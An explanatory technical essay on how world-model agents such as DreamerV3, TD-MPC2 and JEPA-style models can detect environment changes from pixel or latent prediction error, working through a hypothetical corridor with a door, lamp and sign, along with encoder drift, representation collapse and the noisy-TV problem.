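Pixel reconstruction requires no prior knowledge of the task. Every method that filters the image needs some criterion for what is relevant, and that criterion can be wrong. The default version of Zhang and colleagues' model directs attention to whatever responds to the agent's actions or stays consistent within an episode. In the ball-in-cup task the ball moves only passively, so the model lost track of it and the agent's return was about 100. When the reward also guided attention, the return rose to about 300. But Freed and colleagues concede that a latent state shaped by one reward function may have to be learned again when the reward changes.

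The right action can also depend on small visual details. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) trains an agent called DIAMOND inside a world model that generates each frame by diffusion. The paper compares this model's frames with those of IRIS, a world model that compresses each frame into a short list of discrete codes. In the Atari game Asterix, IRIS's frames turned an enemy into a reward and back again from one step to the next, an error of a few pixels that changes whether the agent should approach or avoid the object.

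DIAMOND scored 3,699 on Asterix, against 854 for IRIS and 932 for DreamerV3. Over 26 games, with about two hours of play in each, it averaged 1.46 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, compared with 1.05 for IRIS and 1.10 for DreamerV3. But it scored far lower than DreamerV3 on some games, such as Bank Heist (20 against 649) and Frostbite (274 against 909). Alonso and colleagues say better visual detail probably caused the gains, but they urge caution because DIAMOND and its rivals are built very differently.

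The Asterix example supports keeping fine detail in the model. It doesn't support using summed pixel error to measure how much an error matters, because a few wrong pixels barely raise the sum even when they turn an enemy into a reward.

Sharper predictions can even make the summed error less useful. When DIAMOND generates a frame in a single denoising step, it averages the possible outcomes, so an unpredictable opponent in the game Boxing comes out blurred. With three steps, the model settles on one outcome and the image is crisp. In the corridor, the blurred prediction is a half-lit lamp, with an error of 1 at every time step. A crisp prediction shows the lamp either on or off. If its four pixels flicker together, the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average doubles to 2, and each wrong guess about the lamp produces a larger error than the locked door does.

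Pixel error can also reveal what a filtered latent state has left out. Suppose a task-filtered model, trained to discard whatever didn't affect reward, has dropped the corridor's sign. An engineer can train a separate decoder to rebuild the image from that latent state, without letting the decoder's training change the state. The decoder's best prediction is a half-lit sign, so the sign's four pixels are wrong at every step, whereas a model that remembers the sign is wrong only at the start of an episode. The decoded image has to be compared with the camera image. PP-Mare, the pixel detector that Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues tested, compares two decoded images and would miss the sign. The error at the sign also exists before Sign rule takes effect, so it can't serve as an alarm, but it shows where to look once pushing the door starts to fail.

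### When to rely on raw error

Reconstruction is a reasonable default training objective when the background is plain or the model is large, but a poor one when a small model is trained on busy, moving scenes. The results for the two sizes of DreamerV3 suggest that model size can determine whether reconstruction is a good choice for the same images.

How useful raw prediction error is for detection depends mainly on how much of what the sensors record is relevant to the task. On a robot arm that reports a dozen joint angles, nearly every unexpected reading is worth investigating, and checking raw error sensor by sensor takes little computation and is hard to beat. With a camera in a room where things keep changing, most of the error will come from things that don't matter to the task.

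Error in predicting appearance is still sometimes a useful warning. *VIGOR* (2026), which presents a method for making agents robust to visual change, finds that DreamerV3's performance drops sharply under strong, unfamiliar changes of background, lighting colour or camera position. But pixel error doesn't distinguish damaging visual changes from harmless ones. In Repaint, it is 30 whether the agent then stands still or walks through the door as before.

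A detector that keeps the individual pixel errors can at least separate Repaint from Lock. Under Lock, four neighbouring pixels are wrong by 0.8, only immediately after a push, while under Repaint 3,000 pixels are wrong by 0.1 whatever the agent does. Summing the errors discards their positions and timing.

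## Error in predicting latent states

When a world model fails to predict a change in the image, the size of the latent prediction error depends on how far the change moves the latent state, not on how many pixels it covers. That distance depends on what information the encoder learned to keep.

### Two measures of the gap

The usual measure in Dreamer-type models is latent surprise, the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Suppose such a model gives the corridor's door one latent variable with 16 codes and the lamp another. When the agent pushes the door, the prior puts nearly all its probability on "open". Under Lock, the posterior puts nearly all of its probability on "shut". With DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture, the favoured code gets 0.9906 and every other code gets 0.000625, so

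KL = 0.9906 ln(0.9906/0.000625) + 0.000625 ln(0.000625/0.9906) ≈ 7.3 nats

The prior gives the lamp equal probability of being "on" or "off", and the posterior puts nearly all the probability on one of them, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is about ln 2, or 0.7 nats, at every step.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, predict a single point in latent space instead of a probability distribution. An encoder turns each frame into a vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and the action:

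zₜ = enc(xₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

error = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) trains both networks from pixels with this error as the main loss. DINO-WM uses the same kind of squared error but keeps a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, frozen. V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 learn by filling in missing parts of videos. To test them, researchers measure the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual latent vectors of future frames. They often call this distance "surprise" too, but "latent surprise" below means only the KL divergence.

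Suppose a JEPA encodes the door in the corridor as +1 when open and −1 when shut, and the lamp as +1 when on and −1 when off. Lock then produces a squared error of 2² = 4. The best prediction for the lamp is 0, so its squared error is 1 at every step.

| | Squared pixel error | Latent surprise (nats) | Squared latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, every step | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Lock, at each push | 2.56 | 7.3 | 4 |
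| Repaint | 30 | Depends on the encoder | Depends on the encoder |

The lock stands out from the lamp most clearly in latent surprise, which is about ten times higher for the lock, because the KL divergence accounts for the prior's confidence.

Repaint's score depends on how the encoder responds to the new shade, which training did not constrain because the wallpaper never varied. The encoder might map the new shade to the old latent state, for an error of 0, or change several latent variables at once, for a larger error than Lock's. As with pixel error, Swap scores the same as Lock, and Shortcut scores 0 on the agent's usual path.

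### What the training objective keeps

Predicting in latent space lets the encoder discard details that can't be predicted. Suppose a lamp flickers at random, and a JEPA's encoder represents it as +s or −s with equal probability at each step. The best prediction is 0, so the lamp adds s² to the squared-error loss at every step, and the encoder can remove this loss by shrinking s to 0. A model that predicts pixels can't remove the loss this way, because the lamp's pixels are part of the target whatever the encoder does. In Dreamer-type models, the KL terms discourage encoding the lamp, but the reconstruction loss encourages it.

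The same calculation gives a different answer for the door. A trained model predicts the door perfectly, so the door adds nothing to the loss at any scale s, and the loss gives the encoder no reason to keep it. An encoder with only this objective could shrink everything to 0, a failure called representation collapse. To prevent that, Maes and colleagues add a second term:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg(Z)

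SIGReg projects the latent vectors Z onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a normal distribution. It therefore pushes the vectors to spread out evenly in every direction. Features that vary but are still predictable can provide this spread without increasing prediction error.

The corridor's sign differs between episodes, but the model can predict it from the previous frame. The objective does not distinguish the sign from the door, although only the door affected reward during training. Keeping the sign is useful if Sign rule later takes effect, but only by luck. A predictably looping video on the wallpaper would be an equally good candidate for the latent state.

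Maes and colleagues deliberately leave reward out because they want a model that works for many tasks. Without reward, however, an encoder can also lose details that matter. When they decoded the model's predictions for a robot arm moving a cube, the layout of the scene was preserved, but finer details, such as the angle of the gripper, were partly lost. The model also did worse than two other models on the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this task has too little variety to fill a high-dimensional latent space. The corridor has even less variety, so an encoder trained with the same pressure to spread out its latent states might encode the lamp after all.

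### Can latent error detect impossible events?

Developmental psychologists study infants' grasp of physics by measuring whether they look longer at impossible events than at possible ones. Researchers run the same test, called violation of expectation, on video models, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. The test shows whether the error responds to how the world behaves as well as to how it looks. It doesn't test for task relevance, because an event can matter to a task without breaking any law of physics, as when a door turns out to be locked.

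Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA pairs of videos that were identical except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. They slid a short window along each video, predicted the latent vectors of the window's later frames from its earlier ones, and averaged the error over the whole video. V-JEPA passed a pair if the impossible video had the higher average error. It passed 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, where guessing gives 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two large language models that accept video did only slightly better than untrained networks.

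The IntPhys result is strong evidence because each scene has four videos, arranged so that an event possible in one setting is impossible in the other. A model that merely had higher prediction error on one kind of motion would pass only half the pairs. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports similar scores for a large V-JEPA model, at 89.4%, 73.0% and 59.9% on the three benchmarks.

V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on some properties, including whether objects pass through each other and whether they react to collisions. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy for each property, so their figures are upper bounds. Using the same number of frames for every property lowered V-JEPA's scores slightly.

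A more serious limitation for change detection is that the test compares matched pairs of possible and impossible videos. On the IntPhys videos about vanishing objects, the impossible video's error exceeded its partner's by 0.008 on average. The possible videos had an average error of 0.560, with a standard deviation between scenes of 0.016, twice the effect of a vanishing object. If the scores are roughly normal, the AUROC for judging single videos would be about 0.65. Using each video's highest error instead of its average raises this to about 0.86, because averaging dilutes the effect of a brief violation.

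An agent at a locked door has to judge a single video, since it has no matching recording of the same moment with the door open. Its task is easier than these figures suggest if it always works in the same corridor, because ordinary scenes there differ less. But ordinary events can also be hard to predict. Garrido and colleagues found that an object entering the frame caused a spike in error, and they filtered out such spikes by taking the lowest error over several context lengths.

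The pairwise results also weakened on harder videos. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used photorealistic scenes with longer occlusions and moving cameras. V-JEPA's accuracy fell from 98.3% on the original benchmark to 53.8%, and V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5%, compared with 96.4% for people. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that frame-by-frame errors follow similar curves for possible and impossible videos, so a little noise can decide which average is higher. *Time-JEPA* (2026) added physical time-series data to a video model's training and reached 57.8% on GRASP, 2.2 percentage points above a comparable model trained without that data.

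A model may correctly identify the video with a violation because of prediction error elsewhere in the video. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the average over the predicted frames. For one small V-JEPA model trained on videos from infants' head cameras, accuracy on videos that test continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when they counted only the error at the violation. Most of that model's apparent success therefore depended on error elsewhere. Averaging can also hide a correct response. For another small model, early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, and in 24 of those only the local error gave the right answer.

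### Stopping and falling, with and without support

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, designed an experiment to separate physical impossibility from the motion itself. They rendered a sphere falling toward a platform that is either solid or has a gap. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is possible only on the solid platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

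They made 256 versions of each case by varying the sphere's size, position and colour and the camera's position. They rendered each version in its original colours, with a shifted hue throughout, and with a hue that shifts partway through, which gave 3,072 clips in total. V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the latent vectors of the other 36. For a given platform, the first 12 frames are the same whether the sphere later stops or falls, so the model makes the same prediction for both outcomes. The difference in error depends only on which outcome is closer to that prediction.

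Stopping produced the higher average error on both platforms. The impossible event therefore had a higher error than the possible one over the gap, but a lower error on the solid platform.

| Platform | Impossible event | Impossible minus possible error | False alarms | Missed violations | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Falling | −0.0067 | 100% | 46% | 27.1% |
| Gap | Stopping | +0.0069 | 38% | 1% | 80.7% |
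| Average of both | | | 69% | 23% | 53.9% |

For the last three columns, Hristov and colleagues chose one error threshold on 24 separate versions and applied it unchanged to the rest. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of possible clips that the threshold passes and the share of impossible clips that it flags, so 50% is chance. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which a sphere came to rest on a solid platform.

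Changing the threshold would not help much. On the solid platform, the AUROC was 0.083, so the possible event nearly always had the higher score. Reversing the rule to flag low errors would correct detection on the solid platform but make it fail on the platform with a gap. Averaging the two platforms would have nearly cancelled the error differences and made V-JEPA 2 appear merely insensitive.

Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA passed 98% of the GRASP pairs that test support but did poorly on whether solid objects block each other. V-JEPA 2 likewise gave a high error to a sphere resting on nothing but failed on the sphere that fell through a platform. A model that has higher error for anything that stops in mid-fall, supported or not, would produce both models' results. GRASP's designers made its videos to be judged one at a time, so its pairs may not expose such a bias as IntPhys's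 groups of four would.

The experiment does not show why stopping has the higher error. The model may predict that the sphere will keep falling whatever lies beneath it. Motionless images may also be harder for it to predict. In a separate test on 192 videos of physical interactions, Hristov and colleagues replaced each short stretch of video with a single repeated frame. The still version had a higher average error than the original. They caution that repeating a frame changes both the content and the history that the model sees.

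### Colour and physics in the latent state

Colour changes could raise or lower the error. In the videos of physical interactions, shifting the hue of a whole stretch lowered V-JEPA 2's error by 0.0031, and darkening it lowered the error by 0.0027. Changing only the last four frames had no clear effect. These models encode the whole stretch before predicting, so the frames to be predicted can influence the prediction, which limits what the test can establish.

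Colour changes raised prediction error in models that take actions as input. All three models that Hristov and colleagues tested also had higher error when given the wrong action, so their predictions depend on what the agent does. But in a block-pushing task, a hue change raised DINO-WM's error about 16 times as much as a reversed action did, after the researchers matched the two for how much they altered the image.

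Maes and colleagues found that moving objects abruptly to random places raised LeWorldModel's error significantly in three environments, while changing an object's colour did not. The lack of a significant rise doesn't show that colour has no effect, though, and in the later tests on the block-pushing task, changing the hue raised LeWorldModel's error more than reversing an action did. Painting the block the same blue as the agent gave a higher error than painting it orange in 233 of 256 episodes, although both changed the image equally. This sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault, because a block that looks like the agent could well confuse a policy.

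The blue–orange gap shrank from 0.493 to 0.111 when the earlier frames also showed the new colour, probably because the predictor could then carry it forward. Repaint might therefore cause a spike in the monitored error that fades once the new colour enters the model's history. Lock would produce an error at each push as long as the model predicts that the door will open.

Hristov and colleagues tested what information latent states contain by training linear probes, simple classifiers that take frozen latent states as input, on videos from IntPhys 2. Probes on V-JEPA 2 identified which of four appearances a video had with 97.7% accuracy (chance is 25%) and distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy (chance is 50%). For VideoMAE2, which predicts pixels, the accuracies were 95.3% and 49.2%. V-JEPA 2 therefore contains some physical information that the probes did not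 find in VideoMAE2, although the test used only 57 scenes and the researchers settled on its final form after seeing earlier results. A latent state can contain such information without the prediction error reflecting it.

V-JEPA 2's latent states are less sensitive to appearance in the final layer than in the first, but a colour change still moves them further than an impossible event does. Rotating a video's hue by 90 degrees moved its first-layer latent state by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, and its final-layer state by 8%. Replacing a possible event with an impossible one moved the final-layer state by only 2%.

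The experiments are limited evidence about agents because the spheres, cameras and lighting are all synthetic and come from one family of scenes, and V-JEPA 2 was trained on general video. The training data for a world model of the corridor includes that door opening many times, so the model's error at the locked door should be much clearer. Latent error should therefore be a better signal in a familiar, stable environment than the benchmark scores suggest, but this benefit comes from a narrow range of experience and doesn't make the latent state sensitive to what matters.

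### A faulty sensor or a changed world

High latent surprise can also mean that a sensor has failed. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use it to choose which sensors an agent should ignore. At each step, their method compares subsets of the sensors and keeps the subset x⁽ⁱ⁾ with the lowest latent surprise:

arg min KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, x⁽ⁱ⁾) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

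The agent then acts on the latent state encoded from that subset. A missing sensor would itself be surprising, so the researchers randomly drop sensors during training. With many sensors, checking every subset would take too long, so they use a faster search that performs about as well.

They tested the method on DreamerV3 agents in the CARLA driving simulator and Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. Latent surprise rose as they added more noise to the sensors. With glare, blocked views, delays and other faults, the method scored highest overall in Safety Gymnasium. In CARLA, it kept rewards high as up to five sensors failed, and under random pixel noise it roughly matched an agent trained on such noise. At least one sensor always worked in these experiments.

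An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to fall back on. When an image fails the reconstruction-error check described earlier, the agent acts on the world model's own predictions until an acceptable image arrives, and then resets its history. In a four-lane driving task, this method beat the alternatives under every type of noise tested.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, instead treat high latent surprise as a sign that the environment has changed. Yang's CUSUM alarm is based on the same interpretation. An agent should trust its model and ignore the observation if the sensor is faulty, but trust the observation and revise its model if the environment has changed.

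When the corridor's agent pushes the door and the camera shows it still shut, the latent surprise is 7.3 nats. If the door is locked but the agent dismisses the image as a camera fault, it continues as though it had gone through, never reaches the reward, and loses 0.206 per trip. If the camera is faulty but the agent believes the image, it takes the detour and loses 0.385.

The score cannot settle the question, because it depends on the image only through the posterior. A broken camera that produces the same image as a locked door produces exactly the same latent surprise. Bayes' rule shows what this means for the agent's beliefs, where s is the score:

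P(change | s) / P(fault | s) = [P(s | change) / P(s | fault)] × [P(change) / P(fault)]

If changes and faults are equally likely to produce a given score, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the score does not change the odds. An agent whose camera fails ten times as often as doors lock should still consider a fault ten times as likely as a locked door after the alarm. A larger score would help distinguish them only if one cause usually produced larger scores than the other. Faults produce a wide range of scores because latent surprise rises with the amount of noise, so a moderate fault can produce the same score as a locked door.

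Several sensors together can give stronger evidence that the model's prediction is wrong. If the camera shows a shut door and a bump sensor registers an impact, a locked door would explain both readings, whereas sensor error would require two independent faults at once. But selecting the sensors with the lowest surprise discards this evidence. It would drop the camera and the bump sensor, which both contradict the prediction, and keep a sensor that cannot detect the door.

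## Encoder drift and representation collapse

Latent prediction error is a distance in a space that the encoder defines, and training can shrink, rotate or rearrange that space while the environment stays the same. Halving every latent coordinate, in both predictions and outcomes, cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving prediction. In the extreme case, the encoder maps every image to the same vector, the predictor learns to output that vector, and the error is 0.

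The units of latent prediction error are arbitrary even when the representation doesn't shrink. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if a JEPA predicts perfectly, multiplying every latent vector by any one invertible matrix and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the error at zero. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), which presents a method for training latent world models while they are in use, reports an average squared error of 0.021 on moving a cube and 1.27 on reaching with an arm, both under training conditions. The second error is about 60 times the first, but the paper warns against comparing them because each model learned its own latent space.

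### What collapse does to an alarm

The previous section's hypothetical JEPA encodes the corridor's door and lamp each as +1 or −1. Suppose an engineer has set the alarm threshold at 2, between the lamp's error and Lock's.

| Encoder | Lamp error, every step | Lock error, at each push | Does every coordinate still vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Every coordinate halved | 0.25 | 1 | Yes, half as much |
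| Same vector for every image | 0 | 0 | No |
| Door's coordinate constant | 1 | 0 | All but the door's |
| Open and shut doors merged after a push | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Only a healthy encoder triggers an alarm set for high prediction error. Full collapse is the easiest failure to notice, because prediction error stays at zero and the latent state is useless for choosing actions. When only some latent coordinates collapse, the total error looks normal because task-irrelevant sources, such as a lamp, still produce their usual error.

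LeWorldModel shows something close to this partial loss on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. When Maes and colleagues trained small networks to recover physical quantities from its latent states, the correlation between recovered and true values was 0.998 for the gripper's position but only 0.213 for its rotation. DINO-WM's pretrained encoder reached 0.917 for rotation. LeWorldModel's prediction error would therefore probably not reveal a fault that affected only the gripper's rotation.

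Merging is harder to find. During training, a push always opens the corridor's door, so an encoder that receives the agent's actions, as Dreamer's does through its history, could set the door's code from the push alone. After Lock, the code would still switch to "open" at every push, and the prediction error would be 0 although the door stays shut. Statistics from the training data can't reveal this fault, because the data contain no locked doors. Merging can also be useful, since an encoder that merges the old and new wallpaper is unaffected by Repaint.

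### Stop-gradients and slow-moving targets

The simplest example of why latent prediction leads to collapse is an encoder that multiplies a number x by a weight w, with a predictor that multiplies the result by p. If y is the next observation, the error is

E[(pwx − wy)²] = w² E[(px − y)²]

Unless the prediction is perfect, training can lower this error by shrinking w. A stop-gradient removes that incentive by treating the target wy as a constant. The gradient for w is then 2pw E[x(px − y)]. The best predictor p makes E[x(px − y)] zero, so w stops changing when p is optimal.

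*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result for linear encoders with many coordinates. The proof assumes a fixed policy, a predictor that is always optimal and infinitely small learning steps. Under these conditions, the vectors that make up the representation keep their lengths and the angles between them, so vectors that start out different can't become the same. In 100 randomly generated environments, removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the optimal predictor made the vectors begin to align. With realistic step sizes, the representation partially collapsed even with the stop-gradient and an optimal predictor. The theorem explains why full collapse is avoidable, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained encoder has kept every coordinate.

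Many models also compute the target with a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's. According to *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the paper that introduced the BYOL method described this second encoder as essential, but later experiments found that the stop-gradient was critical.

The slow-moving encoder makes prediction error harder to interpret during training, because the prediction and the target come from encoders of different ages and part of the error is only lag. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each update, encoder versions more than about 69 updates old still make up half of it. Maes and colleagues add that training with these two devices doesn't, in general, minimise any well-defined objective, so a falling loss is weak evidence that the model is improving.

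### Penalties that spread out the latent states

Another approach is to penalise collapse directly. PLDM, an earlier JEPA that Maes and colleagues used as a baseline, adds a variance penalty for each coordinate:

max(0, 1 − standard deviation across the batch)

Halving a coordinate whose standard deviation is 1 now adds a variance penalty of 0.5, multiplied by a weight of 18 in Maes and colleagues' version. A covariance penalty discourages coordinates from varying together, because otherwise the encoder could satisfy the variance penalty with many copies of one feature. Copies would also distort an alarm, because storing a door in two coordinates raises the error for Lock from 4 to 8.

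Neither penalty controls which features provide the variation. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) gives an example of a useless encoder that satisfies both. Suppose each video has a random background that stays fixed throughout, and the encoder copies only the background. The latent state never changes within a video, so a predictor that repeats its input has zero error. Backgrounds differ between videos, so every coordinate varies, and the coordinates are independent. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latent state has no information about anything that moves.

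Sobal and colleagues then trained models on a million short sequences of a moving dot and tested whether a linear probe could recover its position. The joint-embedding models worked well when the background changed at every frame but failed when it stayed fixed, even after tuning. A model trained on reconstruction worked in both cases unless the background was much brighter than the dot. Li's contrastive agent had also handled moving video better than Dreamer did, so the main danger for latent prediction may be a background that is easy to predict. The corridor's sign is also easy to predict, and an encoder that kept only the sign would satisfy both penalties and give Lock an error of 0.

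Encoders don't always prefer predictable features. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) found in controlled experiments that an encoder can represent an unpredictable feature better when it helps to predict others, as a traffic light helps to predict whether cars will stop. The corridor's lamp doesn't help to predict anything else, so the argument that an encoder will discard it still holds.

Some models instead prevent collapse by predicting which action connects two successive latent states. *AnyGoal* (2026) reports that the Sensorimotor World Model uses this method in place of LeWorldModel's regulariser. In Sobal and colleagues' tests, the method handled every background with one dot but failed with three, because it learns only what the agent controls. In the corridor, it would encode the door but not the sign.

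LeWorldModel's SIGReg largely fixes the scale of the latent space, so an encoder that halved its coordinates would be penalised. But the normal distribution it favours is unchanged by rotation, so the space can still rotate. LeWorldModel planned worse than PLDM between two rooms, yet Maes and colleagues' probes recovered the agent's position as accurately from LeWorldModel as from PLDM, which complicates their explanation of the weak planning. The problem may lie in the predictor or the planner. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) applies the same kind of regulariser to several random subspaces of the latent state instead of the whole.

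### Bounded latent states in TD-MPC2 and Dreamer

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, split the latent vector into groups and apply a softmax to each, so that the numbers in a group are positive and add up to 1. They introduced this normalisation to stop gradients from exploding, and found it essential for stable training. It also limits how much a change can add to the prediction error, because the squared distance between two such groups is at most 2, however drastic the change.

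To avoid collapse, TD-MPC2 relies on a stop-gradient and on predicting reward and value from the latent state. A constant latent state couldn't support these predictions, but they give the encoder little training signal to separate observations that lead to the same reward. Normalising the latent state doesn't prevent collapse, because a constant vector also meets the normalisation's conditions.

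Dreamer's main safeguard against collapse is reconstruction, since a constant latent state can't reproduce varied images. The 1-nat floor on the KL terms also helps. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) specifies that the floor applies after summing over all the latent variables, so they share a single nat.

Sharing the nat can weaken the response to Lock. At each step, the corridor's lamp uses about 0.69 nats, which leaves 0.31 for everything else before the KL terms have any effect. The prior could therefore give "open" a probability of only 0.73 after a push, and training would not correct it at that step. If the other 0.27 went to "shut", a locked door would produce a latent surprise of 1.3 nats instead of 7.3. This is a worst case, and training on other steps may sharpen the prior anyway. An engineer should still measure how confident the prior is at important moments,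 because the loss doesn't force it to be confident.

### Drift without collapse

An encoder that hasn't collapsed can still drift. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, the representation's vectors keep their lengths and the angles between them but rotate as training continues. Suppose an image of an open door and a lit lamp has the code (1, 1), and further training rotates the latent space by 90 degrees. The code becomes (−1, 1), at a squared distance of 4 from the old one, which equals the error from a locked door even though the corridor hasn't changed. If the predictor rotates with the encoder, the current prediction error is unaffected, but comparisons with codes stored before the rotation are wrong.

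Changes of scale also affect the current error. If training shrinks the latent space to 60% of its size, Lock's error falls from 4 to 1.44, below the threshold of 2. If the space grows by half, the lamp's error becomes 2.25 and sets off the alarm at every step. A rolling baseline adjusts to either change but doesn't indicate which one happened.

To measure drift, researchers usually encode the same inputs with an earlier and a later version of a network. Comparing the codes directly measures all movement, including rotation. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether the two versions place the same inputs near each other:

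CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain one row per input, with each column's mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the codes differ only by a rotation and uniform scaling, so it would be 1 for the rotated corridor.

*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) measured CKA and the correlation between individual codes in a network that learned a series of tasks. CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring versions and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, while the correlation fell substantially. Much of the drift was therefore close to a rotation. An image encoder trained from scratch in *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models* (2026) changed more. Its CKA with its starting point fell to 0.46 after 50,000 steps, although CKA between neighbouring versions stayed above 0.95 from step 30,000. Comparing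 only neighbouring versions can therefore miss a large total change.

Drift doesn't always harm performance. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) studied a language model with a single training run per method, and the method that moved the codes for mathematics questions most also improved the model's predictions of the answers most. CKA and direct drift ranked the methods differently, and the paper recommends direct drift when a later layer, such as a reward head, reads the codes in fixed coordinates. None of these measurements comes from an agent that keeps training its world model, so how fast such an agent's encoder drifts remains uncertain.

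### Tests for drift and collapse

| Test | What it rules out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encode a fixed set of observations | A change in the environment or in where the agent goes | Situations missing from the set |
| Freeze the encoder | Encoder drift as the cause of a change in error | Features the encoder never learned |
| Train probes on the latent states | A low error caused by lost information | Quantities that nobody chose to probe |

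For the first test, an engineer saves some observations and actions before deployment, then runs them through each new version of the model. If the error rises on new data but not on the saved data, the cause is the environment or the agent's behaviour. The error on the saved data can also serve as a unit of measurement. After the latent space shrinks to 60%, the lamp's error on the saved data is 0.36, and Lock's 1.44 is still four times as large.

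Measuring encoder drift requires giving each version of the encoder identical inputs. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) shows that CKA between two different sets of game frames mostly reflects whether the frames come from matching moments in an episode. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) keeps the inputs the same by replaying recorded expert trajectories through each version of a robot policy, instead of letting each version choose its own actions. The images used for the comparison must also stay out of training, as in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning* (2026), or the network may preserve its representations of them better than those of other images.

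*JEPA-TTT* records trajectories under the changed dynamics, encodes them once with a frozen encoder, and compares the predictor's error on this fixed data before and after adaptation. Any fall in error must come from better prediction. But a frozen encoder also keeps its biases, such as DINO-WM's sensitivity to hue.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show why probes and prediction tests are both necessary. They scored a model by the share of variance in the encoded latent states that its predictions explained over many steps. Halving every coordinate doesn't change this score, but a collapsed coordinate drops out of it because the score weights each coordinate by its variance. In a simulated cart-pole task, adding noise to perfect dynamics lowered the prediction score and the reward but left probe accuracy at 100%. Adding noise to the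 encoder instead ruined the prediction score, while probe accuracy, and sometimes the reward, stayed high.

They then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their latent predictions were poor after a few steps. Probes usually recovered positions with 0% to 7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers, but the range for velocities was 3% to 22%, and models trained on images did much worse than models given the true state. A monitor on such a model may therefore respond weakly to changes that mainly affect speed, such as extra friction.

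A probe for merged observations needs examples of each one. An engineer worried about locked doors can set one up, or edit an image to show the door still shut after a push, and then check that the encoder gives it a different code from an open door.

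## Telling random noise from a real change

Some prediction error remains even when the world model is perfect and its encoder never drifts, because part of the environment, such as the corridor's lamp, is random. A detector has to ignore that error but still register the error from a locked door.

### The noisy TV

The problem is best known from research on curiosity, in which an agent gets an internal reward whenever it fails to predict an outcome. Prediction error is high in places the agent hasn't explored, so the reward draws it there, then fades as the model learns. But a television showing random static never becomes predictable, so the reward for watching it doesn't fade, and the agent may stay in front of it.

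*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) implemented this thought experiment in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a reward in the farthest one. The agent never found the reward without curiosity, but with it usually learned to reach the reward every time. Adding a TV and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, although some long runs still succeeded.

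A better model doesn't solve this problem. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model's average surprise equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is. They add that an environment with no randomness can cause the same problem if the model is too simple to learn it or the agent sees too little of it.

### Dividing by the expected error

The usual remedy is to have the model predict a variance σ² as well as a mean μ, then divide each squared error by the variance:

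z² = (x − μ)² / σ²

If the predicted variances are right, z² averages 1 for every pixel, however noisy it is. The model has to predict the variance from the current situation, because the same pixel can be random at one moment and predictable at the next. For example, the corridor's sign is unpredictable in the first frame of an episode and constant afterwards.

The lamp's pixels have a standard deviation of 0.5. Most other pixels never varied in training, so their standard deviation is 0. Dividing by 0 is impossible, so suppose the engineer sets a minimum of 0.02.

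| | Squared error | Squared error ÷ variance | Squared error − variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, every step | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Lock, at each push | 2.56 | 6,400 | 2.56 |
| Repaint, every step | 30 | 75,000 | 28.8 |

Dividing by the learned variance keeps the lamp's noise from being mistaken for a real change. Lock's error goes from 2.56 times the lamp's to 1,600 times. But Repaint still scores about 12 times as high as Lock, because the door and the wallpaper were equally predictable in training. A variance learned from data corrects for noise but not for irrelevance to the task.

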